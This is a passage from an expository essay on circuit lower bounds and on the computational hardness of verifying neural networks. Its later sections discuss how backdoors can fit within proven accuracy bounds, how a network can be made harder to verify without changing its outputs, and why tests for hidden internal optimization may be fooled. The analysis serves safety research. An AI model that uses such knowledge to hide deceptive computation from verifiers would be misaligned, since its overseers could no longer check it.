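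Lijie Chen, Shuichi Hirahara and Hanlin Ren published such a procedure in 2024, and Zeyong Li soon simplified it. Both build on a tree construction by Oliver Korten. In Li's version, for a circuit C that turns n bits into 2n, the procedure is:

1. Write down all 2n-bit strings, cut each in half, and use the halves as the leaves of a binary tree.
2. For each pair of neighbouring nodes, find the alphabetically first n-bit string from which C produces the pair, and write it in the node above. Finish each subtree before starting the next.
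3. Stop at the first pair that C never produces. There must be one, because the leaves include every 2n-bit string.

Although the tree has exponentially many nodes, a polynomial number of strings is enough to describe the whole run. Everything filled in before the stop lies in a small number of complete subtrees, and applying C repeatedly to a subtree's top node regenerates the rest of that subtree.

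Two competing provers each send the verifier such a description. If they disagree about a node, the verifier applies C to both strings and follows the disagreement down the tree. It reaches either a leaf, whose correct value is known, or two different strings from which C produces the same pair, in which case the alphabetically first string is right. If one prover claims to have got further than the other, the verifier starts this comparison at the node where the other stopped. It can therefore identify the honest prover if there is one.

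S₂E is the class of problems that a verifier can decide in time 2^O(n) by comparing messages from two provers in this way. It contains E^NP. Li proved that some problem in S₂E has no circuits of size 2ⁿ/n for any large enough n. The previous best lower bound for slightly larger classes was only half-exponential.

The proof relativizes, but the relativization barrier doesn't block it because the result holds relative to every oracle. However, the algebrization barrier, which applies to all relativizing arguments, rules out a proof of the same kind for NEXP. The procedure constructs one hard function and provides no efficient test that many other functions would pass, so it lacks the largeness property that the natural proofs barrier requires.

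### Small bounds with large consequences

Circuit lower bounds for problems in NP itself are still very weak. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (November 2026) notes that not even a superlinear lower bound on circuit size is known for any function in NP. Even modest circuit bounds would imply lower bounds on running time, because circuits of size O(T log T) can simulate any program that runs for T steps on a standard model of a computer.

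Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam found in 2018 that for certain problems a slightly superlinear lower bound would be enough for a major breakthrough, an effect called hardness magnification. Lijie Chen, Ce Jin and Williams showed in 2019 that it occurs for every sufficiently sparse problem in NP, meaning one with at most 2^(N^o(1)) "yes" inputs of length N. One example is deciding whether a truth table with N entries has an unusually small circuit. If such a problem needs circuits of size N^(1+ε) for some ε > 0, then for every fixed k, some problem in NP needs circuits larger than nᵏ.

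To see why, suppose that all problems in NP have circuits of size nᵏ:

1. Compress the N-bit input to a hash of N^o(1) bits, with a circuit of nearly linear size. Because there are so few "yes" inputs, the hash can be long enough to give each of them a different value.
2. For each position i, ask whether a "yes" input with this hash has a 1 at position i. These are NP questions about very short strings, so by assumption each needs a circuit of only N^o(1) gates.
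3. Compare the answers with the actual input, and accept if all N bits match.

The total is N^(1+o(1)) gates, so a bound of N^(1+ε) would contradict the assumption.

Magnification might avoid the natural proofs barrier because the bound concerns one special problem. Chen, Hirahara and colleagues proved in 2020 that slightly superlinear bounds for certain versions of the truth-table problem would even imply that no natural property is useful against P/poly.

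The same work identified a new obstacle, the locality barrier. If we replace the small circuits in step 2 with oracle gates that have only N^o(1) inputs each, the construction works without any assumption. The problem therefore has nearly linear circuits with these gates. Many existing lower bound proofs still work when the circuits have a few such gates, so adapting them to this problem would prove that those circuits don't exist, which is false. For some restricted types of circuit, researchers already have bounds of the required size for problems that look easier, but the locality barrier explains why they can't simply transfer the proofs. So far magnification has not separated any classes.

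### VP versus VNP

The largest recent advance concerns algebraic circuits, which compute polynomials from variables and constants by adding and multiplying. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of P versus NP, called VP versus VNP. VP contains the families of polynomials of polynomial degree that have polynomial-size algebraic circuits. VNP contains the families obtained by summing such polynomials over all 0–1 settings of some of their variables, and these sums can have exponentially many terms.

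The standard examples are the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For any n × n matrix, both add up products of one entry from each row and column, but the permanent has no minus signs. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant still has polynomial-size circuits, while the best known circuits for the permanent have size around 2ⁿ. Over any field where 1 and −1 differ, VP equals VNP exactly when the permanent is in VP.

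On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that the permanent is not in VP, and OpenAI released another proof a few hours later. Both have formal versions in the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds on circuit size as

2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) for Anthropic and 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)) for OpenAI.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, writes Anthropic's bound as n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), which makes it easier to see how slowly the exponent grows. If the hidden constant c is 1, the bound for n = 2²⁰, about a million, is n^2.7, not far above the trivial bound of about n², the number of matrix entries the circuit has to read. For n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound is n¹⁰. OpenAI's bound gives n^2.1 and n^5.6 for the same sizes.

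For matrices of realistic size, a bound on formulas may be stronger than Anthropic's circuit bound. A formula is a circuit that uses each intermediate result only once. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, from Anthropic's website, proves a bound proportional to n⁴/log n. The proof takes a block of about log n entries in different rows and columns, and shows that the number of times the formula uses the block's variables is at least proportional to n². The matrix contains about n²/log n disjoint blocks, and multiplying this by n² gives the bound. With all constants set to 1, the circuit bound overtakes the formula bound only at about n = 2⁶⁰.

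The new theorem covers circuits of any depth. According to Garlík and colleagues, the best general result until November was that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits of constant depth. The method behind that result proves its bound for the product of many matrices, a polynomial that is itself in VP. The method therefore relies on the limits of shallow circuits and could not have separated VP from VNP.

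### A rank case and a diagonalization case

Lance Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that Anthropic's proof splits into two cases, one of which uses a rank argument and the other diagonalization.

Rank can be used to prove lower bounds. For example, the coefficients of the 2×2 permanent, ad + bc, form a table of rank 2 when the rows are a and b and the columns are c and d. Any product of a polynomial in a and b with a polynomial in c and d has a table of rank at most 1, so writing the permanent as a sum of such products takes at least two of them.

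However, ad − bc also has rank 2. For larger matrices, if we separate the variables in the top half of the rows from the others, the determinant and the permanent have the same rank, which is 184,756 for n = 20. The determinant has small circuits, so this measure can't prove that the permanent has none. A proof for general circuits needs a measure that has different values for the two polynomials, or something other than rank.

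Anthropic's proof divides the cases using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, which Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. The spectrum is the set of all rank-like measures that behave consistently when we add or multiply objects. Strassen proved that, in the long run, one object can be converted into another unless one of these measures rules it out. So either some measure shows that a conversion is impossible, or the conversion exists and the proof can use it.

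Aaronson describes both companies' proofs as a highly nontrivial "compression" or "shortening" with a diagonalization at the end. Presumably the compression comes from the case where no measure prevents it. The diagonalization then has to produce a polynomial in VNP that differs from every polynomial with small circuits.

Anthropic's proof also answers the question that motivated geometric complexity theory, a programme by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni. They hoped to use algebraic geometry and representation theory to show that the permanent of a matrix cannot be written as the determinant of a slightly larger one. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix, ad + bc, is easy to write as a determinant by changing b to −b. For n × n matrices, the larger matrix must have at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) rows, because determinants have polynomial-size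 circuits.

### Was there an algebraic natural proofs barrier?

Many algebraic lower bounds are proved by finding an equation in the coefficients of a polynomial that holds for every polynomial with small circuits but fails for the hard one. For instance, the square of a linear expression px + qy has coefficients A = p², B = 2pq and C = q², so B² − 4AC = 0. The polynomial x² + y² has B² − 4AC = −4, so it is not such a square.

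Two groups of researchers proposed in 2017 that proofs of this form might face their own barrier. An equation is useful if every polynomial in VP satisfies it, and constructive if small algebraic circuits can compute it. Largeness is automatic, because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point. The barrier would hold if VP had no efficiently computable equations. But algebraic complexity has no equally trusted counterpart to pseudorandom functions, so the barrier remained only a possibility.

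The evidence on whether efficient equations exist was mixed. *On the Existence of Algebraic Natural Proofs* (2020) proves that they exist for the polynomials in VP, and even in VNP, whose coefficients are small whole numbers. Kumar, Ramya and colleagues (2020) prove in *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* that if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, then VNP as a whole has no efficient equations. Neither result decides whether VP as a whole has them. The November bounds are far below exponential, so they don't establish the assumption about the permanent.

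Aaronson thinks the new proofs should evade the natural proofs barrier because they use diagonalization, which can produce a hard polynomial without relying on an efficient equation that most other polynomials would violate. He also suspects that the proofs evade an algebraic version of relativization, but says he can't yet explain how. These are an expert's first impressions, and nobody has proved which of the barriers' conditions the proofs violate.

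### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A day later, OpenAI proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication, a problem that is easy by the standards of this section. The textbook method multiplies two n × n matrices using n³ multiplications, and in October OpenAI had reduced the exponent to 2.25. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) explains that, by the new theorem, every arithmetic circuit for the problem, over any field, has at least n^2.25/2 multiplication or division gates. Together, the two results show that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For n = 1,000, the bound is about 2.8 million gates, compared with a billion multiplications for the textbook method.

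This result had to overcome a separate barrier. We can represent the multiplication of n × n matrices as a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with n² positions along each side. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of simple tensors that add up to it, and is at least the number of multiplications needed. A rank method converts tensors linearly into ordinary matrices and compares their ranks. In 2017 Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg and colleagues proved that no rank method can give a lower bound above eight times the side length, which is 8n² here. OpenAI's lower bound exceeds 8n² when n is greater than 65,536, so its proof must use more than a rank method.

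### Why the Boolean questions remain open

An algebraic circuit has to compute a polynomial correctly over a whole field, using only arithmetic. A Boolean circuit for the permanent of 0-1 matrices only has to be correct on those matrices, and it can work with individual bits. For example, the last binary digit of the permanent is easy to compute. It equals the last digit of the determinant, because signs make no difference modulo 2. Valiant found efficient algorithms for any fixed number of final binary digits.

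Computational Complexity gives another sign that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean circuits. A randomized algorithm can quickly decide whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial, by evaluating it at random points. The Boolean version of this problem is satisfiability, which is NP-complete even for circuits of depth 2. The Boolean counterpart of the November theorem would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth O((log n)²) cannot count the solutions of NP problems. Even that is weaker than NP not being in P/poly, and it does not follow from VP ≠ VNP. The matrix multiplication theorem also gives no bound for Boolean circuits.

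The known implication is from Boolean lower bounds to algebraic ones. If VP and VNP were equal for circuits whose only constants are 1 and −1, then NP would be contained in P/poly, so a proof that NP is not in P/poly would also have separated these versions of VP and VNP. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) comes close to a Boolean result by proving that either these versions of VP and VNP differ, or some problem solvable in nondeterministic time 2^O(n) needs circuits of nearly maximum size, or both. The November proofs show that these versions differ, since a small circuit with only these constants would work over every field. The theorem therefore no longer implies anything about Boolean circuits.

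Experts disagree about what will come next. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. The matrix multiplication bound impressed him more. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, and that he now feels "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

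Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he predicts, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". He points out that a proof would have to show, among other things, that no set of neural network weights solves a problem such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. He sees no good approach to this. A commenter replied that proving the Kepler conjecture also required ruling out every possible arrangement of spheres, and that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months.

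Fortnow and Aaronson disagree less about existing methods than about how quickly new ones will appear. Fortnow's pessimism about existing methods seems right, because none of the recent results proves even a superlinear lower bound on general Boolean circuits for a problem in NP. 张 reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) that Varun Kanade of Oxford also expects P versus NP to require new mathematics. But this is little evidence about when that mathematics will appear, and Aaronson can point to a lower bound he had thought almost as hard, which OpenAI proved seven weeks after the matching algorithm.

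| Technique | Result | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Williams's method with an ACC0 algorithm | NEXP, and later nondeterministic quasi-polynomial time, is not contained in ACC0 | Largeness, and treating circuits as black boxes |
| Williams's method with the 2026 3-SAT algorithm | Some problem in E^NP has no linear-size circuits | Largeness, and treating circuits as black boxes |
| Range avoidance | Some problem in S₂E has no circuits of size 2ⁿ/n | Largeness (the proof relativizes) |
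| Hardness magnification | No separation so far | Possibly largeness, but the locality barrier remains |
| Compression and diagonalization | VP ≠ VNP | Not yet established, though Aaronson expects diagonalization to evade natural proofs |
| OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof | At least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions | Relying on a rank method alone |

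## How hard is it to prove something about one given network?

Circuit lower bounds must cover every circuit in a class, whereas a safety proof can concern a single network with known weights. This makes the safety proof easier for some networks. But a network's weights can encode any logical puzzle, and proving that network safe may require proving that the puzzle has no solution.

### Turning a formula into a network

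Consider the formula

(x OR y) AND (NOT x OR y) AND (NOT y).

No values of x and y satisfy it. The last clause requires y to be 0, so the first requires x to be 1 and the second requires x to be 0.

Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks Is Hard*, give a recipe for turning any such formula into a ReLU network. It uses a ramp function r(t), which is 0 for t up to ½, then rises in a straight line, and is 1 from ¾ upwards. Two ReLUs are enough to build it:

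r(t) = 2 ReLU(2t − 1) − 2 ReLU(2t − 1.5).

The inputs x and y can be any numbers from 0 to 1. The network then works as follows:

1. Apply r to the value of each literal, which is x for the literal x and 1 − x for NOT x.
2. For each clause, add up the results and apply r again.
3. Add up the values of all m clauses, subtract m − 1, and apply r once more to get the output.

On the input x = 0.9, y = 0.3, the three clauses have values 1, 0 and 1, so the output is r(2 − 2) = 0. Without the second clause, the formula would be satisfiable, and the same input would give r(2 − 1) = 1.

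If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network also outputs 0 on inputs strictly between 0 and 1. When we round each input to the nearest bit, some clause has only false literals. Each of these literals had a value of at most ½ before rounding, so r maps them all to 0. The clause's value is therefore 0, and so is the output.

If any output above 0 is forbidden, the network is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The translation is fast and the network is small (21 hidden neurons in the example), so an efficient verifier for all ReLU networks could efficiently recognise unsatisfiable formulas, a task as hard as any in coNP.

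Verification is also in coNP, because an unsafe network has a short certificate. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a list of the ReLUs active on a bad input is enough. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a bad input efficiently. Deciding whether a ReLU network is safe on every input is therefore coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out that complete verifiers, tools that always end with a proof or a counterexample, solve this problem.

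The problem is not necessarily easier for simpler networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it remains coNP-complete for deep networks with only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. However, that result needs inputs with more and more digits. If a computer stores the input in 16 bits, one can test all 65,536 possible values.

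Networks that repeatedly process their own output, as language models do when they write text, can be harder to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that even approximating the worst-case output of a network four neurons wide is undecidable if there is no limit on the number of steps. The result again assumes numbers of unlimited length. With fixed precision, such a network has finitely many states, so the problem is decidable in principle.

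### How long must a proof be?

A safe network might have a short proof of safety that is hard to find, or it might have no short proof at all. If every safe network had a proof of polynomial length that an efficient checker could verify, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. If they are right, in every proof system some safe networks have no short proof. The conjecture that NP ≠ coNP is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow every safe network to have a short proof, as long as the proofs were hard to find.

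Researchers have proved that some weak proof systems require long proofs of certain statements. Resolution, for example, has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A refutation of a formula applies this rule repeatedly until it produces a contradiction. The pigeonhole formula encodes the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can sit in n holes without any two sharing. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of this formula has a length exponential in n.

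With 10 holes, this formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses, and the recipe above turns it into a safe network with about 4,100 hidden neurons. Someone who recognizes the pigeonhole problem in the network can prove it safe by pointing out that 11 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only 10. Stronger systems such as Extended Frege can express this counting argument and have polynomial-length proofs for every n. So a safety proof can be far shorter when the prover understands what the network computes and the proof system can express that understanding.

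All these results are about families of networks that grow without limit, so they don't determine the length of the shortest proof for any particular network.

### Finding circuits and computing averages

Questions about a network's structure can be harder than questions about its outputs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the problems of finding the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. One of these is to find a sufficient circuit, a set of at most u neurons that still gives the network's output after we delete all the others.

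For a single input, this problem is NP-complete, and we can easily check a proposed set of neurons by running it. But if the circuit has to match the network on every input, checking it is itself a verification problem, and the search becomes complete for Σ₂ᵖ. This class is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy and contains questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, ...?"

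| Question about a network | For one input or a given set of inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can deleting at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output stay the same if we delete any k neurons of a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Polynomial time | Open |
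| What is a sufficient circuit, of any size, with one neuron that it needs? | Polynomial time | Open |

Finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard for shallow networks, and also if we accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one.

If the circuit can be any size, we can find one by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron we deleted. The resulting circuit is sufficient and needs that last neuron, but it may contain many others that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method tends to find circuits of this kind, which would help explain why such circuits can match a network on test data but fail elsewhere.

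Proving that a network does no internal optimization might be at least as hard. Under the definition sketched earlier, the proof has to rule out every pair of sub-circuit and decoder, and testing each pair may require reasoning about all inputs. This resembles the complement of a Σ₂ᵖ problem, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the problem is equally hard.

A less demanding goal is to estimate the average of a network's output over all inputs, such as its failure rate. Random sampling does this with an error proportional to 1/√N for N samples, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples. Feischl and colleagues prove that no algorithm, even one that reads the weights, has a better rate for all networks with three hidden layers, provided that the strong exponential time hypothesis holds. Under this hypothesis, trying every input is essentially the best way to solve satisfiability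 problems with long clauses.

But the strong hypothesis implies the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The strong hypothesis is therefore false too, and the bound no longer has a proof. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) concluded that simple enumeration is essentially the best way to solve several verification problems on networks with few inputs, and that result no longer has a proof either. Verification is still coNP-complete, because that result does not depend on either hypothesis. Computing averages exactly is also still NP-hard, because the average output of the network in the recipe is 0 if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

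### Is it impossible to certify alignment?

Some authors have drawn much broader conclusions from these results. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of these properties:

- It is sound, so it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is fully general (Agarwal's term is "complete"), so it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all inputs.
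- It is tractable, so it runs in polynomial time.

Half of the argument is that verification is hard, and that half is correct. If P ≠ NP, no tractable procedure is both sound and fully general for all ReLU networks.

The other half is supposed to hold even if P = NP. A tractable procedure can run a system on only polynomially many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one might agree on all of those. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 if its input, a number from 0 to 1, is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that never tries such an input can't tell them apart.

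However, Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, which here includes θ. The verifier can simply compare θ with 0.05, a check that is sound, fully general for these classifiers and takes one step. The argument therefore applies only to verifiers that treat the system as a black box. If P = NP, a verifier could also use the weights of any ReLU network to decide in polynomial time whether some input produces a forbidden output, so this half of the argument adds no independent barrier. The impossibility claim still holds for ReLU networks as a whole, but it only restates that the problem is coNP-complete.

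Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A sound but crude method, which tracks the range of possible values at each neuron, certified at most 49% of the square. This seems to be a limitation of the method. The 32 neurons divide the square into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each, so checking the corners of the regions gives its exact minimum. The property may also be false on the full square, since the network was only 95% accurate.

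The coNP-completeness of verification doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify, let alone that it is unsafe. Researchers have proved safety properties of neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Yet *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues from coNP-completeness and four other supposed impossibilities that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, and that no AI system can be safety-critical in the engineering sense.

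### Are trained networks easier?

Defenders of interpretability often accept that a network could contain an undetectable obfuscated circuit, but doubt that training would produce one. No algorithm can verify every program, yet people have verified important human-written programs. Gradient descent also finds only some of the networks that the weights could express, and these may be unusually well organised. If deception depends on a few high-level features, for example, a checker might be able to ignore most of the low-level computation.

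This is a good reply to the claim that verification can't work, but it gives much less reason to expect that verification will work, because nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to verify. Adolfi and colleagues consider whether trained networks have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or that conflict with each other. This might only show that the methods are poor.

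*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) disproves one version of the reply, which is that hard networks depend on precisely tuned weights, so a little random noise would make them easy. The proof turns each clause of a formula into four ReLUs, so that the network's largest possible output is one third of the maximum number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose m clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas where at most 90% can. For these formulas, the largest output is either m/3 or at most 0.3m, and a threshold halfway between these values is m/60 away from both.

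If random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, is added to every weight, its total effect also grows in proportion to m, but is smaller than m/60 with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The noisy network therefore almost always has the same answer as the original. Unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, no exact verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. But an adversary may have designed the starting network, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical trained networks.

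### What verifiers can do

The best evidence about trained networks comes from an annual competition between verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, in which 13 tools took part. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs should have, and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

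The winner, α,β-CROWN, first computes upper and lower bounds on the values inside the network that hold for all the inputs in the set. These bounds often show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive on that set, so it behaves linearly there. If the bounds on the output are too loose to prove the property, the tool picks a ReLU that can switch, considers the active and inactive cases separately, and computes tighter bounds for each. With u such ReLUs, there could be 2ᵘ cases, but good bounds eliminate many of them at once.

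One set of tasks uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. The time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds. A set at the other extreme uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its tasks range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values.

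So large size alone doesn't make a network impossible to verify. But most of the image tasks only concern small changes to one chosen picture, and such changes can switch few ReLUs on or off. The chatbot safety tasks concern a small classifier that takes a language model's representations of sentences as input, not the language model itself.

Relusplitter, a tool that supplied some of the tasks, rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can switch, without changing the function the network computes. The same property is then harder to verify, so the difficulty depends on the network's structure as well as its function. This supports the view that a well-organised network would be easier to verify, but it also means that someone could make a network harder to verify without changing any of its outputs.

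The network in the proof also differs from the one that runs. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round every result. For inputs very close to the boundary of a property, the verdict can depend on which software runs the network.

### Compact proofs

Knowing how a network works helps in proving something about its performance on all its inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these models, each with one layer and one attention head, from different random starting points. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

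The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller, so most of the attention goes to the largest number, which the models then copy to the output.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that each compute a lower bound on a model's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound. The table gives averages over the 151 models. The last column shows how many numbers one would still need to measure to describe the model fully, if the explanation behind the proof is right.

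| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without separating averages from deviations | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion operations. The second proof is about four million times shorter. Attention outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can't cause a wrong answer if none of them could alone. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other.

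The third proof is even shorter because it never goes through all combinations of three numbers. It bounds different parts of the model separately and assumes that their worst cases coincide, which is often far too pessimistic. If we know that some parts barely depend on one of their inputs, we can treat their average exactly and assume the worst only about the small deviations. This raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length.

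Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, but understanding how a model worked made it possible to shorten proofs without making the bounds meaningless. Some proofs assume that the attention pattern depends on a single direction in the model's internal space. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models where this assumption was more accurate.

The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern anyone could identify. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, and suggest using heuristic estimates instead of worst-case bounds.

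These proofs are also far from ruling out rare failures. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, which is more than enough for a backdoor.

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later work obtained useful bounds for a transformer trained on modular addition and for models trained on more general group operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. People wrote all of these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. The paper explores automating this work with an auxiliary network that finds features shared between layers, but does not yet produce a formal proof.

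### Proofs about parts of language models

Recent proofs about language models cover single components or small regions of inputs. Interpretability researchers often replace a layer with a simpler stand-in network whose features are easier to understand. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study how closely the stand-in matches the layer when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. They form a convex region around the resulting internal states and use a verifier to bound the difference everywhere in that region.

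In the first layer of GPT-2, the proven bound on the difference was typically below 1 in every coordinate, about as large as the changes the synonyms cause in the model itself. The bound was larger in later layers. Retraining the stand-in for layer 6 with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%, but the proofs still guaranteed only that two or three of the 20 most active features would remain in the top 20. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to synonyms. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

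Ladner and Althoff had to analyse each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model. *BlockCert* (2025) also works block by block. It applies a theorem checked in Lean to TinyLlama, a small language model, but its error bounds were measured on sample prompts, so the result is not a proof about all inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, such as which words receive the most, for every small perturbation of a given input.

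Other researchers verify whole circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this method and compact proofs still work only on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that attempts to verify circuits discovered in trained models failed, and instead constructs small circuits designed to be verifiable.

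So far, the optimistic reply holds for small networks and for small regions of inputs. No one has proved a safety property of a complete modern language model over all its inputs.

### The missing specification

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel once took 20 person-years. One of the new results is that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

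AI systems could presumably also write the compact proofs that people have so far written by hand. Errors would still accumulate, but the work of proving would be less of an obstacle than the lack of a precise statement to prove. "No memory errors" means the same thing for every program, and the correct answer for a model that finds the largest of four numbers is just as clear. But to prove that a language model contains no unwanted internal optimization, someone would first have to decide which decoders to allow, how many candidates count as a search, and which objectives are acceptable.

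## Is there a natural proofs barrier for detecting internal optimization?

Suppose researchers agreed on a definition of unwanted internal optimization under which every circuit either contains it or is harmless. They might then look for a fast test that certifies harmless circuits. The natural proofs barrier applies to a similar kind of test. If strong pseudorandom functions exist, any constructive test that accepts a non-negligible fraction of all functions must also accept some that have small circuits.

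The same argument for a safety test takes only a few lines. Nobody appears to have published it in this form, although *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies computational barriers to the related task of filtering unsafe content. For trained networks, the argument holds only by analogy, and it depends on a premise about which circuits look alike.

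### The argument

Let G be a source of harmless circuits, such as a training procedure that happens to produce only those. Suppose a test T has three properties:

- It runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit it reads.
- It never certifies a circuit with unwanted internal optimization.
- It certifies at least a share d of the circuits from G.

Now take as a premise that another source, B, produces only circuits with unwanted internal optimization, and that no efficient test can tell its circuits from those of G. T certifies a circuit from G with probability at least d and a circuit from B with probability 0, so it tells the two sources apart with advantage at least d. By the premise, d must be negligible.

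For example, let d be 1%, and run T on 500 circuits from one of the two sources. If T certifies any of them, the source is G. If the source is G, the probability that T certifies none of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

| | Natural proofs | Safety analogue |
|---|---|---|
| The test reads | A truth table with 2ⁿ entries | A circuit |
| Time allowed | 2^O(n) | Polynomial in the circuit's size |
| It must never accept | Functions with small circuits | Circuits with unwanted internal optimization |
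| It must accept | At least a 2^−O(n) share of all functions | A share d of the harmless circuits from G |
| Obstacle | Pseudorandom functions | Optimizing circuits that look like those from G |
| Status | Theorem, if strong pseudorandom functions exist | Valid argument, but nobody has proved the premise for trained networks |

The premise requires cryptography that stays secure even when the tester can read the entire circuit. A pseudorandom function alone isn't enough, because its security depends on keeping the key secret, and a circuit that computes the function contains the key.

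### Hiding how a circuit works

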